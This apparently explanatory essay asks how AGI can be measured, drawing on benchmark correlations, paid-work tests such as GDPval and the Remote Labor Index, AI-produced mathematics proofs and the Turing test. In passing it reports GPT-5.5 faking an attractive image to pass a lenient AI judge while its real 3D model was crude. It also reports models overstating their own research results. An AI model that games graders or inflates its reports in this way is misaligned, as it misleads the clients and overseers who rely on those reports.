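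Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The data came from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which runs every test in the same way. Ninety-six model configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or office tasks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%, but with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from zero to 33 percentage points. The four work-related benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

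Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, asked whether benchmarks' names reflect what they measure. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight with saturated or unreliable results, and compared how the rest ranked the models. "Reasoning" benchmarks agreed with "knowledge" benchmarks about as well as with other "reasoning" benchmarks. How a test was marked often mattered more than its subject. Tests on which another language model grades free-form answers ranked the models similarly, whatever they were supposed to measure. One well-known test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias.

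This is a failure of discriminant validity. A record on a "reasoning" benchmark is good evidence that a model does better on benchmarks, but much weaker evidence that reasoning in particular has improved. Desai and colleagues note that one dominant general ability could produce the same result, and they did not remove its effect before comparing the labels. In their data, however, models that are better at refusing harmful requests tend to be worse at accepting harmless ones that sound alarming, so no single ability raises every score.

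### Why scores can rise together without general intelligence

Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. A factor analysis of the two would find a common factor, but it would reflect age rather than intelligence. Similarly, newer AI models tend to be larger and trained on more and better data for almost everything, so their scores on different benchmarks can rise together even if no single general ability underlies them.

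A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is

x = s + e,

where s depends only on how much its developer spent, and e is a separate piece of skill or luck for each benchmark. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then

V(s) / [V(s) + V(e)],

where V is the variance, a measure of how much models differ. If spending varies three times as much as the separate parts do, every correlation is 0.75, about what Ilić and Gignac found. The models would show a strong general factor although nothing inside them connected law with mathematics.

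Scores can also correlate because companies share data sources and training methods, and because several models in a sample often come from the same developer. The simplest explanation in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) is that companies make sure each release improves in many areas, perhaps by buying training data for each area. If so, there is no deeper reason why the scores rise together.

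Adjusting for model size and release date can remove the general ability that researchers are looking for, because newer models may have more of it. A better test is a task that nobody trained for. Models have improved on Epoch AI's benchmark of puzzles from a secret game, which companies are unlikely to have trained them on. Models also program almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Separate training for each subject doesn't easily explain either result, so part of the common factor probably reflects skill that carries over from one task to another, at least among puzzles and code.

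### The case for using the factor anyway

A defender of the index can reply that the cause doesn't matter if the index predicts unseen results. Zhu's study has the clearest evidence that it predicts them. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Release date and size explained 46% of the differences between models, while a plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77%, so the average contains information that release date and size don't. Using three factors instead of one average raised the figure to 81%. This small gain was fairly reliable with the statistical methods that fitted best, but with other methods the single average predicted better. The average is therefore a good summary of the benchmarks, though it apparently leaves out some information that would improve predictions.

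Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks that had enough data. This is weaker support than it looks, because any two measures that have risen for years will be highly correlated. Kearns offers a better argument for separating ability from size. In Kearns's model, size influences a few abilities, which produce the scores with some error. The model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a method that ignores measurement error.

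All these studies predict one benchmark from others. Even Zhu's economic tests only imitate work, and when Zhu hid one of them, the predictors still included the other three. Nobody has used this method to show that the index predicts how much useful work a model does for an employer.

The reason scores rise together also matters when developers change which training data they buy. If law and mathematics scores rise together because companies buy data for both, the index will overestimate the legal skill of a model whose developer stops buying legal data. This wouldn't happen if one ability produced both scores. A forecast of AGI depends on which explanation is right, because AGI would have to do work for which no company had bought data.

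The index also provides little evidence about abilities that its benchmarks don't test. Epoch AI tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a long, strategic board game repeatedly. The models play reasonably well from the start, but by August 2026, after more than two years of fast growth on the index, they had shown little or no improvement from one game to the next.

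## Performance at paid work

OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Anyone who accepts that definition can judge systems by how well they do such work, without deciding whether test scores reflect general intelligence. Two tests use samples of paid work, and in February 2026 the best scores on them were 74% and 4%.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

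OpenAI built GDPval, the test with the higher scores. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they picked the occupations with the largest total pay, as long as at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave 44 occupations, from editors to compliance officers, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

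For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with an expert's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two judges agreed 71% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models Patwardhan and colleagues tested, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

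A system exactly as good as the experts would score well below 100% on this scale. If 14% of comparisons are ties, it would win 43% and lose 43%, and its score would be 57% because ties count towards it. GPT-5.2 Pro already scored above that.

The other test is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues describe buying most of its 240 projects from freelancers who had already done them for clients. Three judges compare an AI agent's result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The best agent tested, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). These were mostly small jobs, together worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, so Manus did 1.2% of the work by value.

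Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The agreement rate will be better evidence of reliability now that scores have risen.

These scores have risen fast. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. In November, Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reported Anthropic's figures of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

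Some of the early rise came from better test conditions. In the first round, agents worked on computers with little of the software they needed, and had one hour for projects that had taken people 29 hours on average. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other models. The published scores don't show how much of the gain came from these changes and how much from the models.

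### Why the same models look strong on one test and weak on the other

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them for the test | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical product | Report, email or spreadsheet | Animation, 3D model or floor plan |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in the original paper (2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

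Brand and Burnham point to two differences between GDPval and the RLI, the kind of work and its length. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well. The RLI includes only projects whose results a judge can inspect in a web viewer, so it leans towards pictures, video and sound, and leaves out kinds of programming that produce no visible output.

The kind of work is probably the more important difference. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken people, models did no worse on the longer ones. They took minutes to produce some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. This is also a problem for extending METR's time horizon from software to remote work in general, because the method assumes that longer tasks are harder.

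Both tests supply all the necessary information at the start, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context. Both also leave out physical work and work that involves talking to clients or colleagues. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), the physical tasks that robots can do, mostly in limited settings, take up 34% of US working hours, but robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If physical work is a third of all work by value, an AI that can't do any of it would have to outperform people at more than three quarters of the rest to outperform them at most work overall.

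OpenAI published no GDPval score when it released Astra, as EconoTimes noted in October 2026, though it did publish a score of 72.6% on a test of computer use. GDPval was already close to saturation in February, so the omission doesn't show that Astra did badly. But Brockman was saying "we're there" about a goal that OpenAI defines by work, and GDPval is OpenAI's own test of work. On the RLI, Astra fell short of the freelancer's standard on about four projects in five.

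Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI judge compares models with each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5. The judge doesn't compare models with people, so the rating can't show how close a model is to a professional.

AI judges can also pass too much work. The Center for AI Safety built one and calibrated it on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file.

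Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the marks on average, with partial credit. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. The two results are compatible, because a research plan with two thirds of the right elements may still be unusable.

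### What programmers produced

Programmers adopted AI early, so their output is a good place to look for its effects outside tests. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

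That is slightly more than double, but some of the rise was a company-wide trend. He et al. compared developers who used AI with colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate was 1.46 times. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller changes, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat.

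The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues say that none of their checks shows the value of the added code. The study is also a poor measure of the models' ability. Three new models came out during it, and many programmers regarded two of them as large advances, but AI users did not gain measurably more than non-users after any of the three releases. Few developers were still working without AI by then, so the study could have missed a real effect.

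*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and measured several stages of production. With all three generations of AI tools, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and the number of releases of finished software by 30%.

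Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by weak links. People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and more code is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where 0 would mean that one can't replace the other at all. If x is the amount of code and h the human effort at one stage, and both count equally, the output of that stage is

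y = [(x⁻³ + h⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3).

When x and h are both 1, y is 1. Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%, because h hasn't changed. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights give a ceiling like this.

This formula belongs to the family of averages that Fourati applied to mental abilities. Here p = −3, which penalises a weak part more than the harmonic mean does. Fourati had to choose p, whereas Demirer and colleagues estimated it from data. But their estimate is for stages of making software, so it can't be assumed to hold for memory and reasoning.

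The study also covers four app marketplaces. New apps became more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones. The data can't separate these explanations. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use.

A system that met OpenAI's definition could presumably write code, review it and manage its release. The human bottleneck in review and release is therefore evidence that the tools of 2022 to 2026, as people used them, were not AGI. The tools may have been unable to do this work, or people may not have let them.

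### Whether the ability or the adoption is missing

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. If software that outperforms people at most work were widely used, the rate should be far higher.

It provides little evidence about less dramatic progress. Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up 3% of all working hours. Total hours fall by 1.5% for the same output, so output per hour rises once, by about 1.5%. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of investment, the business cycle and changes in who is employed.

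Sceptics take the missing boom as a sign that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Hong and colleagues give reasons why they might: test designers often base the difficulty on what earlier AI could do, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the test. A model can therefore gain thirty points without becoming much more useful in an office, where the task is vague and nobody has prepared the files.

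The opposing view is that the ability is real but its effects take time to appear. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. They regard adoption and GDP growth as lagging indicators, so they test ability directly. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes the use of AI at work as "widespread but shallow", which fits this view.

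But if delay can explain any disappointing figure, economic results no longer count as evidence. Anyone who appeals to delay should therefore say by when, and in which firms, they expect the effects to appear.

More national statistics won't soon show whether benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work or firms have been slow to reorganise around it, because the figures should be weak for now in either case. The results should differ in firms that have already reorganised and let AI do whole jobs, including the checking. Such a firm could randomly assign similar projects to its staff, the newest model and a model from a year earlier, then record what clients paid for, kept and ordered again. If delay is the main problem, the newest model should do far better than the older one there, even while ordinary firms see little change. If benchmarks are the problem, a large gap in the models' test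 scores should go with only a small gap in accepted work, with staff quietly redoing the rest.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment, and the existing evidence partly supports both sides. In He and colleagues' study of one company, output rose by about 44% with AI in code repositories started since 2022, but only about 12% in older ones. That fits the view that old systems and habits hold AI back.

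The RLI bears on the question more directly because its results don't depend on adoption. No manager or regulator has to approve the agent's use, yet the best system of November 2026 still fails on 59% of the projects, so some of the missing economic effect must be due to a lack of ability. But the top score was only 2.5% about a year earlier, and few firms reorganise that quickly, so the newest models' abilities have hardly had time to affect economic statistics.

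### A hundred billion dollars in profit

The profit threshold in the leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which the companies have since revised, has advantages as a scale. Dollars have a natural zero and equal units, accountants check the totals, and a company can't reach the target by training its model on leaked test questions.

Profit is the difference between what customers pay and what the work costs, and both depend on much besides the system's ability. If three companies sell equally capable systems, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them, and most of the benefit goes to customers. A single seller with a weaker system might earn far more. A company can also make a loss while its models improve quickly, because it is paying for new data centres.

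Earning $100 billion in profit also doesn't require general intelligence. Apple and Saudi Aramco have each earned more than that in a single year, from phones and from oil, and an AI company might do so from advertising. If the threshold is for cumulative profit, a system that earns $5 billion a year would reach it after twenty years without getting any better.

The agreement's wording is also a problem, because it refers to a system's ability to make the profit, while accounts record only profit already made. Until the profit is made, somebody has to judge whether the system could make it, and that judgement is as open to dispute as any other claim about AGI. The threshold makes more sense as a term in a contract between two investors than as a measure of AGI, because the investors mainly need to know when one of them has been paid enough.

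## Solving open problems in mathematics

Testing AI systems on open mathematical problems avoids two common weaknesses of benchmarks, unreliable marking and contamination. Two judges of paid work can disagree about whether a report is good enough, but a mathematical proof is either valid or not, and a computer can check it. If the problem was open, the model also had no answer to memorise in training.

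Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in 2024. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it and kept nearly all of them unpublished. Leading models at first solved fewer than 2%, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, which consists of research-level problems. However, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of the answers. FrontierMath also marks only the final answer, so a model can get full marks without a proof by guessing from a pattern in small cases. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can solve problems that mathematicians had already solved.

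Epoch AI has since built a second benchmark from problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. *FrontierMath* explains that isolated successes had been hard to interpret, because it was often unclear whether a problem mattered or how hard people had tried to solve it.

A problem may also be considered open only because its solution is little known. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash in October 2025 after OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had instead found the solutions in published papers that the maintainer of the problem list didn't know about.

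Mathematicians increasingly check proofs with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted to prove. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, because a theorem can take a few lines to state even when its proof takes millions.

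### The results of autumn 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI counts 63% of these problems as fully solved and says the model solved special cases of another 27%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it.

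One of these results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can stray from the standard estimate. The relevant zeros lie in the strip of complex numbers with real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that they all have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing region along each edge of the strip. The model proved that no zeros have real part greater than 7/8, which limits the error in the estimate to roughly x^(7/8).

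On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof lowers the limit to roughly x^(1/2). For primes below a trillion, that is about one million instead of 32 billion, ignoring smaller factors. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

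OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version a day later. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

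On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers therefore takes about n^2.25 steps, so doubling n makes the job about 4.8 times as long, compared with 8 times for the method taught in schools. Andreas Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that decades of work had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

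### Why the number of attempts matters

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model made progress on 372 of them, a success rate of 9.3%, or about 5.9% if only full solutions count.

Without the figure of 4,000, it would be hard to say what the successes show. Suppose a weak system has a 0.1% chance of solving any given open problem, and a strong one has a 9.3% chance. If a system tries N problems, with a chance p of solving each, the probability that it solves at least one is

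1 − (1 − p)^N.

The last column gives the likelihood ratio for the news that a system "has solved an open problem" when nobody reports how many others it failed to solve.

| Problems tried | Weak system solves at least one | Strong system solves at least one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.3% | 93 |
| 10 | 1% | 62% | 63 |
| 100 | 10% | almost 100% | 11 |
| 500 | 39% | almost 100% | 2.5 |
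| 4,000 | 98% | almost 100% | 1.02 |

If a company names one problem in advance and its system solves it, that is strong evidence that the company has the stronger system. If it tries 4,000 problems and announces one success, the announcement is almost no evidence of which system it has, because the weak system would have solved about four. The October release is informative because it gives the full count. The model made progress on 372 of the 4,000 problems, which a system that weak could not have done by luck, and it made no progress on more than 3,600.

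OpenAI had disclosed less in the summer, when it announced solutions to ten problems by an early version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 at the prices it charges customers. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried. A mathematician on Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), later passed on a rumour that the number was about 500. If that is true, and each failure cost as much as each success, the whole search would have cost about $100,000, or $10,000 per solution instead of $200.

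The success rate also depends on which problems a company picks. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The second set of problems may have been harder, so the fall to 9% doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

Any list of open problems is also biased, because it contains only problems that people have so far failed to solve, whereas ARC Prize selects tasks that people can do and AI can't. A system could solve some open problems and still be worse than mathematicians at much of their ordinary work. A good mathematician given a few hours for each of the 4,000 problems would surely solve very few, though nobody knows how many.

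One significant theorem is enough to show that AI can do important mathematics at all, no matter how many attempts were made. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the results up to July 2026 an "existence proof" of this ability.

### General reasoning or a special subject

One argument that these results show general reasoning is that they came from general-purpose systems. Deep Blue could only play chess, but in May 2026 OpenAI solved a problem of Erdős's about distances between points with a model it described as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. It had said much the same of its model that reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who credited general training methods and longer thinking during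 the test.

The October results also cover most areas of mathematics, and brute force doesn't easily explain them. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, its service for heavy users. The matrix result is also hard to explain as retrieval, because a model that repeated the majority opinion would have tried to prove that the exponent was 2.

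A sceptic can reply that the models combine known ideas. Leech and colleagues note that the manuscript on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Human mathematicians often combine known ideas too, but they had not made these two methods compatible. Deutsch's view that AGI needs a theory of creativity gives a reason to discount the results, but it doesn't predict which theorems a machine built without such a theory should fail to prove.

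The argument that mathematics is special is based on how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This works best when good answers are easily and reliably told from bad ones. A proof checker can mark millions of attempts without a mathematician reading any of them, but nobody can mark hiring decisions or business plans that way. Members of OpenAI's Olympiad team told Scientific American that the tasks AGI would have to do won't be easy to judge as correct.

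Easy checking also helps after training. OpenAI could discard thousands of failed attempts and lose only computing time, so a success rate of 9.3% was enough to produce a major result. The same rate would be unacceptable in work such as preparing tax returns. An open problem is also stated precisely and doesn't change while someone is working on it, unlike most problems at work.

This argument has a weakness, since the Olympiad model's skill wasn't limited to answers that a computer could check. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medallists had to grade them. Research outside mathematics is a better test of how far such skill extends.

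*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI, which asked models to invent a new way of training AI and compared the results with a recent human invention, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the paper on that method. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain in performance, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method and still didn't fully match it.

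Sol had solved open problems in mathematics by July, so the difference between mathematics and AI research can't be due only to a weaker model. AI research also has measurable results, since a training method either improves a model's scores or doesn't. But each check requires a long and expensive experiment, and the result may be partly noise. Mathematics may therefore differ mainly because its results can be checked quickly, cheaply and exactly. If so, progress in other fields should be fastest where results are quickest and cheapest to check.

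This is one test with one human invention, which was a success selected from many attempts. Other human researchers were looking for better training methods at the same time, and most presumably found nothing as good. A fairer comparison would give human teams the same budget and count their failures. The 15% shows that the models couldn't reliably produce a good research result on demand, but most human researchers might not have done so either.

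### When a proxy becomes a target

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies use their subject (text in Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. They argue that the solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. Companies that rush out solutions as benchmark results skip most of this process.

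The medallists' worry is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. A proxy is useful only while the usual way of improving it also serves the goal. Counting solved problems was a fair way to measure understanding when people had to understand a problem deeply to solve it. Once somebody finds a way to solve problems without human understanding, the count can rise without any gain in understanding.

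The Riemann proof, at about 17 million lines of code, is the most extreme example so far of a solution without understanding. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". By contrast, human experts have made sense of October's result on the zeta function, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

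The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers replies in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and that neither attitude is wrong.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two more replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that the standard of understanding has always changed, and that mathematicians already rely on proofs too long for any one person to absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but thinks mathematicians themselves turned the proxy into a target. Universities have long judged researchers by counting papers, so Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing them.

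In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas behind all 372 results could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave that to AI as well.

Whether people understand a proof matters a great deal to mathematics but less to measuring AGI, because a machine may have reasoned well even if nobody can follow it. For AGI, the risk is that solved problems become a less reliable sign of general ability. When no company was training models to prove theorems, a solved conjecture would have been strong evidence of general ability, because there was no obvious narrower way to solve it. Companies now compete to solve famous problems, which gives them a strong incentive to find a narrower way. The proofs are just as valid, but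 each new one is weaker evidence of what the same system can do outside mathematics.

The 250,000 pages are also relevant to AGI because mathematicians explain their proofs to one another, and an AI as capable as they are should be able to turn its own proof into something they can read. A computer can check the proof but not whether people can understand the explanation, so explaining is the better test of whether a model's ability extends beyond tasks its developers can grade automatically.

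## Declaring that AGI has arrived: from the Turing test to GPT-6 Astra

Chess is an earlier example of a task that seemed to require general ability until somebody found a narrower way to do it. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might refuse a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter said he no longer believed that chess required thought. Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, though it could do nothing except play chess.

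The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, lasted longer. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Turing expected that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of answering correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used a simpler version of the game with one partner at a time. People judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans 67% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then ran the full game with 126 students and 158 online workers. In each of the 1,023 games, an interrogator talked to a person and an AI side by side for up to five minutes before choosing which was the person.

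| System | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

The character GPT-4.5 played was a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, usually wrote fewer than five words and never ended a sentence with a full stop. Even without the character, GPT-4.5 met Turing's threshold of fooling interrogators 30% of the time, and ELIZA came close.

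GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both conditions, so the 37-point difference between them came from its manner. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it could answer exam questions that ELIZA couldn't understand. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a machine had to hide its knowledge to pass.

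Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a machine seems and doesn't directly test intelligence. They don't think GPT-4.5 won by simple tricks alone, because to win each game it had to seem more human than an actual person. That is a good reason to treat the result as evidence of humanlikeness, but it is still weak evidence of general intelligence. Longer games with expert interrogators might also have gone differently.

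### Moving the goalposts

People who think AI is close to AGI often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, meaning that whenever a machine passes a test, the sceptics ask for a harder one. Sceptics sometimes do this because they dislike the result, and sometimes because they have learned that a machine can pass without the ability the test was supposed to reveal. An observer may not be able to tell which reason applies, because in both cases the sceptics reject a test they used to accept.

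In terms of the likelihood ratio, the sceptic has raised the estimated chance of a pass without general intelligence. An observer should ask what supports the new estimate. For Deep Blue, anyone could check that the machine was useless away from the chessboard. For the Turing test, the evidence is ELIZA's score and the effect of the 19-year-old persona. But if a sceptic's only reason is that this machine passed and obviously isn't intelligent, the argument is circular, and no result could change the sceptic's mind.

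Checking when a claim was made also helps. ARC Prize said before it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it wasn't retreating when it repeated this about Astra. But anyone who cites low scores as evidence that AGI hasn't arrived must accept high scores as at least some evidence that it has. ARC Prize had cited low scores this way, and it also accepted high scores as some evidence of AGI.

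Definitions of AGI can also become easier to meet, though people rarely call this moving the goalposts. According to Scientific American, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would be able to read Shakespeare, service a car, joke, fight and "play office politics". The later coffee test, which people often attribute to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Hendrycks and colleagues score only mental abilities. There are good reasons to leave out physical abilities, but doing so makes AGI easier to reach.

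### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". The AGI Society cites this interview for his remark that "we're there", but the published transcript doesn't include it. Fried's account of the briefing gives the same view.

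Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman as making a historical claim, like dating the smartphone era from a phone that lacked most of today's features. That seems a fair reading of "AGI era". But historians can date an era only by looking back, so in September 2026 the claim was a forecast of what people would later say about Astra, not a report that it had passed a test.

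Three days after the release, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived." He had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. If he was right in March, AGI can't have arrived in September. Marcus objected within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. The AGI Society likewise found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

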